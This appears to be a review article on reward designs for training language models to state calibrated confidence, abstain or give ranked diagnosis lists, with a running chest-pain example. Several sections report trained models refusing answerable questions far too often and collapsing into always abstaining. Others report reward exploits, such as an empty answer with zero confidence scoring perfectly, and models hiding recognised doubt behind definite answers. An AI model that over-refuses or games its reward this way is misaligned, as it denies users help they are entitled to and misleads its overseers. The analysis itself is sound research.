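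Tan and colleagues also describe a family of safe rewards that treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. In the chest-pain case, overstating the confidence by 0.4 lowers the average reward by 0.59 and understating it by 0.4 lowers it by 0.11, whereas under RLCR either error lowers it by 0.16. A hospital more concerned about overconfidence might prefer the asymmetric reward. In the experiments, such rewards tended to shift models away from overconfidence. But the one above, though safe in theory, also reduced accuracy on the easy part of one mathematics set from 53.1% to 33.1%.

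### How well it works

Several teams have compared RLCR with a plain single-answer reward. In the table, each arrow goes from the single-answer model's result to the RLCR model's result on the kind of question used in training. The HotpotQA results and the first mathematics row come from Damani and colleagues, the DDXPlus row from Puri and colleagues, the rows marked "six tests" from Lee and Lee, and the row marked "five tests" from Ma and colleagues.

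| Model and training questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% → 61.3% | 0.38 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (six tests) | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (six tests) | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
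| Llama-8B, mathematics (six tests) | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (five tests) | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B, DDXPlus | 50% → 55% | 0.34 → 0.02 |

Calibration error fell in all nine comparisons. Accuracy usually fell too, but by less than a percentage point in six of them. The Llama model is a clear exception. Calibration improved little in programming, where Puri and colleagues found that RLCR lowered ECE only from 0.56 to 0.53.

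On subjects outside the training data, the HotpotQA-trained Qwen2.5 model had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the single-answer reward, and its accuracy was slightly higher (56.2% against 53.9%). An average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question on unfamiliar subjects, the confidences in competing answers often added up to more than 1.

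The low ECE figures also make the model's stated confidence look more informative than it is. A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 0.62 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.24. On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, so a model could get most of that gain by stating the same well-chosen confidence for every answer. The rest comes from telling good answers from bad ones, which the model learned to some extent, as its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

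The result is weaker for medicine. A model that stated 0.55 for every DDXPlus patient would have a Brier score of about 0.25, and the RLCR model scored 0.24. Its overall confidence was right, but a doctor could learn little from its stated confidence about which diagnoses to double-check.

The reward matters more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. RLCR models normally write a short analysis of what could be wrong before giving a confidence score. Without this analysis, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to a model trained with the single-answer reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

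On mathematics, these analyses tended to be generic. To improve them, Damani and colleagues trained the model to imitate 500 examples with analyses by DeepSeek-R1 before applying RLCR. ECE on other subjects fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. In its replies, the model often reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Damani and colleagues had first suspected that the imitation training made the model forget things, but adding a line to the prompt that warned against this error raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the apparent loss of knowledge was due to formatting.

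### Leaving the answers alone

A developer who doesn't want to risk accuracy can train a separate classifier to judge the finished model's answers. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict from each question and response whether the answer was right. It reached an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other subjects, close to RLCR's 0.03 and 0.21. The gap was larger in AUROC on the other subjects, where the classifier scored 0.58 and RLCR 0.68.

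A classifier can be the better choice when questions are similar to those used in training. After training on mathematics, it separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did (0.78 against 0.67), with the same ECE. Lee and Lee found the same pattern with Qwen3-8B. Their separate estimator did better than RLCR on mathematics (0.83 against 0.76) but worse on other subjects (0.57 against 0.66). A hospital with a narrow, stable task and many checked cases might reasonably choose a classifier, though it would have to run another model.

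The same model can also learn to state its confidence without changing its answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) generate each answer first, treat it as fixed, and train only the confidence that follows, a whole number from 0 to 10. They use the logarithmic score as the reward and keep the probability slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the penalty stays finite. Since the reward can't affect the choice of answer, the model can't learn to increase its reward by making deliberate mistakes.

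Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions and used MedQA as one of two tests on unfamiliar material. In the version presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, they report substantially better calibration that carries over to new tasks without further training. The method suits a developer who already has a good medical model, but it can't improve that model's answers.

Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach with the Brier score, starting from the single-answer model. When they applied a confidence-only reward to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero, because an empty answer with a confidence of 0 scores perfectly. When they applied it only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08.

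### Does calibration have to cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward trades some accuracy for calibration. Despite appearances, this is compatible with the theorem behind RLCR, because the theorem describes the best possible end point of training and their argument is about the path towards it.

The chest-pain case shows how both can be true. At the end point, "reflux, 0.55" earns 0.3025 and "coronary syndrome, 0.30" earns 0.09, so the reward clearly favors reflux, the better diagnosis. Early in training, however, the model may still state full confidence in reflux. "Reflux, 1.0" earns 0.10, only 0.01 more than a calibrated "coronary syndrome, 0.30". Until the model learns to lower its confidence in reflux, the reward barely favors the better diagnosis. Under the single-answer reward, the gap between the two diagnoses is 0.25 from the start.

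In the proof by Ma and colleagues, making an overconfident model's confident responses rarer lowers average confidence but removes some correct answers. The result doesn't rule out a step that improves both calibration and accuracy. Shifting probability from "reflux, 1.0" to "reflux, 0.55" lowers confidence without changing accuracy, and also shifting some there from "coronary syndrome" raises accuracy. The theorem in turn doesn't guarantee that a limited model will reach the best end point after a few hundred steps.

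The experiments give mixed evidence that RLCR greatly reduces accuracy. On a 2024 mathematics competition, RLCR scored 32.8% and ordinary GRPO 40.0%. But RLCR scored higher on three of the five tests, and its average was only 0.9 points below GRPO's when both models had to state a confidence. Without that requirement, GRPO averaged 60.4%, so part of the apparent loss may come from the requirement itself.

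In its developers' tests, DCPO, which rewards the answer and the confidence separately, averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, against 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Without this separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258, which is the best evidence that the separation helps.

DCPO's confidence reward could fail in medicine, however. The reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that combines the attempt's own result with the share of the group's attempts that were right. Tan and colleagues note that this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose all eight attempts at each chest-pain question answer "reflux", and the target is then 1 for 55% of the patients and 0 for the others. The average penalty for stating confidence q is 0.55(1 − q) + 0.45q = 0.55 − 0.10q, which is lowest at q = 1, so the model would learn to claim certainty.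 In mathematics, where attempts at a hard problem often disagree, the group's success rate is a better guide. A developer could keep the separate rewards and replace the absolute difference with a squared one.

Even a squared-difference reward can fail if GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Take the eight "reflux" attempts again, with slightly different confidences around q. When reflux is the keyed answer, attempts with higher confidence get more reward, by an amount proportional to 1 − q. When it isn't, attempts with lower confidence get more, by an amount proportional to q. Over many patients, the net push on the confidence is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q, which is zero when q equals the honest value, p. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. The confidence is then pushed up for 55% of the patients and down for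 45%, so it drifts towards 1. Damani and colleagues leave the division out, as do Tan and colleagues, but DCPO keeps it.

Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, is another attempt to reduce the loss of accuracy. The model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. For a right answer, the reward subtracts a penalty if the two confidence levels differ. For a wrong answer, it subtracts a penalty for stating confidence in the reasoning. Using RL-ARC instead of RLCR raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics from 54.8% to 56.5% and lowered its ECE on other subjects from 0.20 to 0.16. For the Llama model, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 56.7% and ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.19.

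The extra penalties also push the stated confidence too low. If both have the same weight w, the best confidence to state in the answer is p/(1 + w·p(1 − p)), which is below p unless the model is certain. With a weight of 0.5, the best reply in the chest-pain case is "reflux, 0.49". This bias is probably not the main reason for the improvement, because a version with only the penalty for wrong answers, which in theory has no such bias, had the lowest ECE on other subjects, at 0.15.

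### Calibrated to the key

In all these formulas, p is the chance that the answer matches the key. This is the number a doctor wants if the key records what a patient turned out to have, but if it records an exam writer's choice, an accurate confidence predicts that choice.

Such a forecast can be near-certain even when experts are divided, as in the earlier example of the cardiologists. It can also be doubtful when experts agree that a treatment is good. If two drugs are equally good and exam writers choose one of them 60% of the time, the best-scoring reply is that drug with a confidence of 0.6, even though it is certainly a good treatment. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that marking errors have a similar effect. If the key is wrong for one question in ten, the best-scoring confidence for an answer that is certainly right is about 0.9.

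The DDXPlus result also depends on its answer key because Puri and colleagues count a diagnosis as correct if it appears anywhere on the patient's reference list. If the list for the chest-pain patient contained all four conditions, an answer of "reflux, 1.0" would be perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who took the 1.0 as the chance of reflux would be badly misled.

A developer can fix some of this without changing the formula by marking each answer against the choice of a randomly drawn member of an expert panel. The model then earns most by stating the share of experts who would agree with its answer. This still wouldn't help the tenant with the broken heater. If 80% of the training questions about withholding rent came from places that allow it, the best-scoring reply would be "yes, 0.8", wherever she lives.

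## Can a model be rewarded for declining to answer?

A model could decline to answer when it is unsure, instead of stating a confidence with every answer. Some researchers encourage this by rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. Models trained this way usually make fewer mistakes but also decline many questions they could have answered. Most of these rewards also don't distinguish between a question that leaves out a necessary fact and a model that lacks the necessary knowledge.

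### What reasoning training does to abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, many of which have no definite answer. They sort the unanswerable questions into six kinds (the examples here are invented):

| Why there is no definite answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows | "In what year will doctors cure Alzheimer's disease?" |
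| The question assumes something false | "Which antibiotic cures influenza?" |
| The answer may have changed since the model's training | "Which drugs did regulators approve last week?" |
| The answer depends on personal views | "Is a longer life worth these side effects?" |
| The case lacks a key detail | The rent case |
| The user's meaning is unclear | "Can I stop taking it?" |

Abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary chat models behind them. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the other was s1.1, built on Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention was lower even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training usually targets. When s1.1 had more room to reason, its accuracy rose further, but its abstention stayed level or fell. A 2026 paper makes a related claim in its title, *Rewarding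 Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*.

Both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning that other models had written, so the 24% doesn't measure the effect of a single-answer reward. Tulu 3 provides better evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention got worse after the RLVR stage. But the reward was only one of the causes. On questions that lacked a key detail, abstention had already dropped sharply when the model was trained to imitate example replies.

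Models often detected the problem and expressed doubt in their reasoning, but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally recognise an unsolvable problem but fail to abstain.

Telling models that errors would be penalized did little to make them abstain in 2025. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave eleven models 1,273 MedQA questions with an added "I don't know" option and told them they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models never chose that option, although they got 6% to 36% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100, even a model that is wrong only 6% of the time averages about −5 points per question, while one that always abstains gets 0. A few models did respond to the penalty on graduate-level science questions, including GPT-4o, whose abstention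 rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8%.

Current models vary widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the Gemini models about 6%, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and OpenAI's newer Astra 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect an unanswerable question. The small increase isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that can't identify the correct answer can't tell when it is missing.

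### A penalty for wrong answers

The simplest way to train abstention is a three-way reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If an answer has a chance p of being right, then

expected reward for answering = p − c(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which happens when p is greater than c/(1 + c). The developer can therefore set the confidence that an answer requires by choosing c. In the chest-pain case, where "reflux" has a 0.55 chance of being right, the results are:

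| Penalty c | Chance of being right needed to answer | Expected reward for "reflux" | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.80 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.50 | Abstain |

A developer could also vary the penalty depending on which disease the model missed, but the studies below penalize every wrong answer equally.

Some developers also give abstention its own reward, b, which can be positive or negative. Answering then has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds (b + c)/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With c = 1, raising b from 0 to 0.3 moves this threshold from 0.50 to 0.65.

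### Why a small bonus can silence a weak model

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical exam questions in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They used GRPO to train IBM's small Granite-3.3-2B model and Qwen3-4B on MedMCQA, adding "I don't know" to the four options. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied the reward for abstaining. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula above.

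| Model | Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, untrained | – | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite | −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite | −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| Granite | 0 | 0.50 | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen | −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
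| Qwen | −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen | 0 | 0.50 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| Qwen | 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

Without the option to decline, Granite gets about 47% of the questions right. If it could not tell which ones, each answer would have a 0.47 chance of being right, so it would do best to answer everything at a threshold of 0.375 and nothing at 0.50. The results are close to this pattern.

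Granite could partly distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. When abstaining earned 0, it was right on about 71% of the questions it answered. If it had kept that policy when abstaining earned 0.3, its average reward would have been about 0.32, compared with 0.30 for always abstaining. Training can easily miss such a small gain. Once a model always abstains, it also can't learn to answer again, because GRPO provides no training signal when all eight responses to a question earn the same reward.

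With the bonus of 0.3, Qwen's rates of right and wrong answers were both 17 percentage points lower than the untrained model's. Abstaining at random would have removed more than two right answers for each wrong one, so Qwen was better than chance at abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does.

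Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstention consistently reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy, but their table only partly supports this. When abstaining earned 0, Qwen's share of right answers fell about ten points from its level before training, while its share of wrong answers barely changed. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

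### Abstentions that a model never tries

The same method failed to teach Granite to abstain on mathematics problems that require a written answer. Training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining raised its share of correct answers from 46% to 66%, but the model never abstained.

Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of the mathematics problems, despite a prompt to abstain unless it was certain. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight attempts contains an abstention for GRPO to reinforce. In the other groups, the reward for abstaining has no effect.

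To get more abstentions, Jha and colleagues first trained Granite to imitate a set of answers in which they had replaced a random 30% with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model was right on 35% of the mathematics problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. They point out that it gave half as many wrong answers as the untrained model, while its share of right answers was about ten points lower. Compared with the version that never abstained, however, its share of right answers fell by 31 points and its share of wrong ones by only 8. That is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth about four times as much as giving a right one.

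Random replacement teaches a model to use the phrase, but not when to use it. Jha and colleagues also tried replacing only the answers the model had got wrong. The model then abstained about 60% of the time even before reinforcement learning, and its results on mathematics were worse (21% right and 34% wrong), although this method should have worked better.

### Stronger penalties on logic puzzles

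Mohamadi and colleagues got better results with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident. With c = 1, wrong answers fell from about 15% to 2 or 3%. The model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones, so it had learned to tell them apart.

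With c = 10, the model went through a period of abstaining on more than 90% of even the easy puzzles, then returned to answering most of them. With c = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. This was a failure of training, because a better policy existed even at that penalty. When the researchers scored the c = 10 model with a penalty of 20 for wrong answers, it still averaged 0.56 per puzzle, while always abstaining scores 0.

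The collapse probably happened because answering lost the model too many points early in training. About 40% of the untrained model's responses ran past the length limit, and with c = 20 each of those lost 30 points, including an extra penalty for bad formatting. A developer might avoid the collapse by starting with a low penalty and raising it as the model improves, but Mohamadi and colleagues kept each penalty fixed.

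These puzzles all have one provable solution, and the researchers say they have not tested subjective questions or larger models. They suggest c = 100 for medical diagnosis, which would require a model to be more than 99% confident to answer. No answer to the chest-pain case would come close to that when the patient arrives.

### Letting the user set the threshold

A doctor might want a model's best guess while thinking through a case, but near-certainty before acting on its answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper from ByteDance's Seed laboratory, Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to train one model for both purposes. They picked a random threshold t for each mathematics problem, stated it in the prompt, and penalized a wrong answer by t/(1 − t), so that answering has a positive expected reward only when the model's chance of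 being right is above t.

This failed. The model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold t in the prompt, and it refused too often even when t was 0 and wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a noisy training signal. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards may also have contributed. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division makes the abstentions' advantage the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 10.

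They had more success when the model stated a confidence with every answer and a simple rule withheld the answers below the user's threshold. They derived the reward for this by averaging over all thresholds. For each t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which keeps t as the break-even chance. A model that states a confidence of q answers at every threshold up to q and abstains at the rest. The abstentions contribute q − q² to the average, so the total is

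right answer: q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²

wrong answer: −q + (q − q²) = −q²

RLCR gives exactly these rewards, since 1 − (1 − q)² equals 2q − q². Training a model to give honest confidence therefore also prepares it to abstain at any threshold. A doctor who set the threshold at 0.5 would see "reflux, 0.55", while one who set it at 0.75 would see an abstention.

On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter model trained this way was right 39.5% of the time, compared with 36.1% after ordinary training. With a threshold of 0.5, it correctly chose whether to answer or abstain on 78% of the problems, up from 39%.

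Wu and colleagues also tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects. The share of questions on which the model correctly chose whether to answer or abstain rose from 14% before any reinforcement learning to 54%. But the model knew the answer to only 5.8% of the questions, so always abstaining would have been correct 94% of the time. On at least 40% of the questions, it gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.5. These results suggest that calibration learned from mathematics may not transfer well to a clinic.

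### Asking for the missing fact

In the rent case, "I don't know" is a poor reply because the tenant could supply the missing fact if she knew which one was needed. A three-way reward gives 0 to both "I don't know" and "It depends on where you live", so it doesn't encourage the second, better reply.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, do reward the difference. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable mathematics problems. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards are:

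| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| The keyed answer | 1 | – |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without correctly saying what is missing | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", and correctly says what is missing | −1 | 1 |

A second model checks the explanation against a stored reference. In the rent case, "I don't know, because it depends on where the home is" would earn a reward of 1, and asking for the make of the heater would earn 0.3.

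This reward discourages a model from admitting that it lacks knowledge. If a question is answerable but the model never learned the answer, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. Even when a guess has no chance of being right, abstaining has a higher expected reward only if the model thinks the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. The method therefore addresses cases that lack the facts needed for an answer, but it encourages more guessing when the model lacks the knowledge.

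Checking responses against a stored reference also brings back the single answer key. For the chest-pain patient, the reference might name an electrocardiogram, and the checking model might then reject a request for a blood test, even though that would be equally sensible. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their judging models may miss valid explanations.

They tested the model on about 2,900 questions from several subjects:

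| Model | Right on answerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions | Also said what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Untrained, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
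| Abstain-R1, no penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

Including five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the improvement on unanswerable questions without any training. The stated penalties may have had no effect on MedQA because they were the wrong kind of prompt.

As with Granite, the model had to be trained on examples to imitate before the reward could work. Without that first stage, it declined 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but identified what was missing in only 8.5%. Most of its refusals therefore earned only the 0.3 given for the declining phrase, without the rest of the reward, which is given for the explanation.

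### The cost of refusing too much

Liang and colleagues' claim that Abstain-R1 keeps its performance on answerable questions is true only in comparison with the untrained model. The version trained without unanswerable questions answered correctly about ten percentage points more often and almost never declined a question it should have answered. Abstain-R1 declined one in five of those questions, which makes it much less useful to a patient with an ordinary question.

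The three-way reward quantifies this loss. With c = 3, refusing a question that the model has a 0.95 chance of getting right gives up an expected reward of 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80. Answering "reflux" in the chest-pain case has the same expected loss.

The logic puzzles show how common needless refusals can be. Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained with c = 1, which solved 77.5% of the puzzles and abstained on 19.5%, and asked it again whenever it abstained, up to 64 attempts in all. It then solved 92.5% and got about 7% wrong. It solved roughly four in five of the puzzles it had first declined, well above the 50% success rate at which answering begins to earn more reward on average than abstaining.

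A test that contains only unanswerable questions can't detect excessive abstention, since a model that always abstains would get a perfect score. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) evaluates its model on 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts, of which 44.7% are unanswerable, and notes that the benchmark has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. A medical test would need a third class for questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. For those, the model should say it doesn't know or refer the patient to someone else, rather than waste time asking the patient for more facts.

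Even a justified abstention can withhold useful information. With c = 3, the best reply in the chest-pain case is "I don't know", although the model may have good estimates for all four conditions. A doctor deciding which test to order first would want to see those estimates.

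## Rewarding ranked lists of diagnoses

A ranked list would give the doctor in the chest-pain case all four conditions in order of likelihood, whereas an abstention gives none of them. The developer can also keep the existing answer key, because a program or a judging model only has to find the key's diagnosis in the list. It is hard to decide how large the penalty for each extra diagnosis should be. Without a penalty, a model maximizes its reward by adding more diagnoses, but if the penalty is too large, it does best by giving only one again.

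Here is the expected reward for each list in the chest-pain case under four possible rewards:

| List | Hit anywhere | Reciprocal rank | Rank-sensitive (τ = 0.8) | Hit anywhere, minus 0.08 per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** | 0.47 |
| Reflux, coronary syndrome | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.494 | 0.69 |
| Reflux, coronary syndrome, embolism | 0.95 | 0.733 | 0.471 | **0.71** |
| All four | **1.00** | **0.746** | 0.464 | 0.68 |

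The simplest reward is 1 if the diagnosis in the answer key appears anywhere in the list and 0 otherwise. Each added diagnosis raises the expected reward by the probability that it matches the key, and the order of the list has no effect.

Reciprocal rank gives a reward of 1 divided by the position of the keyed diagnosis, so a hit in second place earns 1/2 and a hit in third place earns 1/3. The full list earns 0.55 + 0.30/2 + 0.10/3 + 0.05/4 = 0.746 on average, but only 0.338 in reverse order, so the reward encourages the model to put likely conditions first. However, extra diagnoses at the end of the list don't lower the reward, so adding "broken toe" in fifth place would leave the average at 0.746.

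### A reward that favors a single diagnosis

In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues use a reward meant to favor lists that are short as well as well ordered. If the keyed diagnosis is in position i of a list of n, the model earns

reward = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

and it earns 0 if the diagnosis is missing. The temperature τ controls how quickly the reward falls from one position to the next. With τ = 0.8, the two positions in a two-item list are worth 0.777 and 0.223. The values of the positions add up to 1 however long the list is.

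Hua and colleagues prove that a correct diagnosis earns more when it is nearer the top of the list and when the list is shorter. Both proofs compare lists after the true diagnosis is known, but a model has to choose its list beforehand. The list's expected reward is the sum of each listed condition's probability times the value of its position. Because those values sum to 1, the expected reward is a weighted average of the listed probabilities and can't be higher than the largest of them. For example, listing only reflux has an expected reward of 0.55, while adding coronary syndrome lowers it to 0.777 × 0.55 + 0.223 × 0.30 = 0.494. The reward was designed for differential diagnosis, but a model can maximize its expected reward by giving only the most likely diagnosis, as it would under a single-answer reward.

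A bonus for requesting useful tests could change this. The model gets an extra 0.1 if a judging model rates the requested tests as able to distinguish between the diagnoses on its list. Hua and colleagues don't explain how the judge should treat a one-item list, which has nothing to distinguish. If a single diagnosis gets no bonus, the two-item list scores higher, at 0.594 to 0.55. If it does get the bonus, the single diagnosis still scores higher, at 0.65. The bonus doesn't grow with the list, so it never rewards adding a third diagnosis.

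The trained models wrote much longer lists than either calculation predicts:

| Reward in training | Keyed diagnosis in the first list | Final diagnosis correct | Average items in the first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit anywhere | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| Rank-sensitive, τ = 0.8 | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| Rank-sensitive, τ = 1.5 | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| Rank-sensitive, τ = 0.8 before test results and 1.5 after | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

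The prompt probably explains much of the gap. The model was told to give a list of up to ten items that was very likely to contain the final diagnosis, so it may have had few very short lists to learn from. The reward for a hit also changes little with length when lists are long. With τ = 0.8, cutting a list from ten items to five raises the reward for a hit among those five by only 0.2%. With τ = 1.5 the gain is 3.6%, which is still small but consistent with the shorter lists in that row. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the reward would eventually reduce a list to one diagnosis with a different prompt or longer training.

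As τ approaches 0, Hua and colleagues' formula gives a reward of 1 if the correct diagnosis is ranked first and 0 if it is ranked anywhere else. This is a single-answer reward for the top diagnosis, although Hua and colleagues describe it as the hit-anywhere reward.

### Charging for each diagnosis

A fixed penalty for each item is a simple compromise. If a list gets a reward of 1 for including the correct diagnosis anywhere, and each item subtracts c, adding a condition with probability p changes the expected reward by p − c. The condition therefore belongs on the list if p is greater than c. With c = 0.08, the best list for the chest-pain patient is reflux, coronary syndrome and embolism, with an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.24 = 0.71. Adding dissection would lower the expected reward by 0.03, because its probability is only 0.05.

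Unlike the temperature in the formula above, this charge has a meaning that a doctor could discuss. Setting it at 0.08 treats any condition with less than an 8% chance as not worth the reader's attention. That rule is questionable for aortic dissection, which can kill, so a single charge is too crude when some diseases are much more dangerous to miss than others.

The fixed charge doesn't reward good ordering. Combining it with reciprocal rank would, but it would also change which conditions belong on the list. A condition in position k would add p/k − c to the expected reward, so its probability p would have to be above k × c. With c = 0.08, the third condition would need a probability above 0.24, and embolism would drop off the list. Dividing the charge by k as well fixes this. Each condition then adds (p − c)/k, so the best list contains every condition with a probability above c, with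 the most likely first. In the chest-pain case, this gives the same three conditions and an expected reward of 0.587.

Outside medicine, *Rank-GRPO* (2025) uses a related reward for models that recommend items to users in conversation. A relevant item in position j earns 1/log₂(j + 1), and every item beyond the number requested incurs a penalty. A fixed number suits recommendations better than diagnoses, because a patient with a typical rash may need one diagnosis and a patient with chest pain may need four. The method's way of assigning credit might be more useful in medicine. If a list of twenty contains the keyed diagnosis, ordinary GRPO reinforces all twenty items. *Rank-GRPO* credits each item only for hits at its own position or later, so padding after the correct diagnosis earns no credit.

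### Exam questions with ranked answers

Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested the uncharged rewards on exam questions. They started with AlphaMed's 19,778 multiple-choice training questions and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite those that still made sense without their options, which left 14,382. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer each one with a list, using three different rewards:

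- a hit anywhere in the list, found by matching text
- reciprocal rank, also found by matching text
- reciprocal rank, with GPT-4.1 mini deciding whether an item means the same as the keyed answer

Half of each reward was for correct formatting. The table compares the results with those of the starting model and the version trained on multiple-choice questions. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the keyed answer's position in the list, counting 0 when the list omits it.

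| Training | List accuracy | Mean reciprocal rank | Items per valid list | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.96% | 33.07% | 2.39 | 13.43% |
| Multiple choice | 40.06% | 33.00% | 2.29 | 39.34% |
| Lists, hit anywhere | 56.61% | 40.26% | 5.94 | 22.40% |
| Lists, reciprocal rank | 61.60% | 44.89% | 16.97 | 18.23% |
| Lists, reciprocal rank with a judge | 60.90% | 48.68% | 4.46 | 20.49% |

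All three list rewards raised list accuracy by at least 16 percentage points, partly because the lists were longer. But the mean reciprocal rank also rose, and a correct answer in tenth place adds only 0.1 to a question's score, so the models must also have become better at putting the right answer near the top.

The judged reward looks like the best of the three. The model trained with it came within a point of the highest list accuracy, with lists about a quarter as long. The same model judged both the training and test answers, which could have favored this reward, but a version trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge scored almost as well (59.34%).

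List training also made the models worse at giving single answers. The list-trained models got about 18% to 22% of multiple-choice questions right, roughly half the score of the model trained on multiple choice. The starting model scored only 13.43%, but it reached 31.24% when told to reason first, so its lower score probably reflects badly formatted answers more than missing knowledge. On open-ended questions that asked for a single answer, the starting model scored 43.19% and the list-trained models scored between 19% and 30%.

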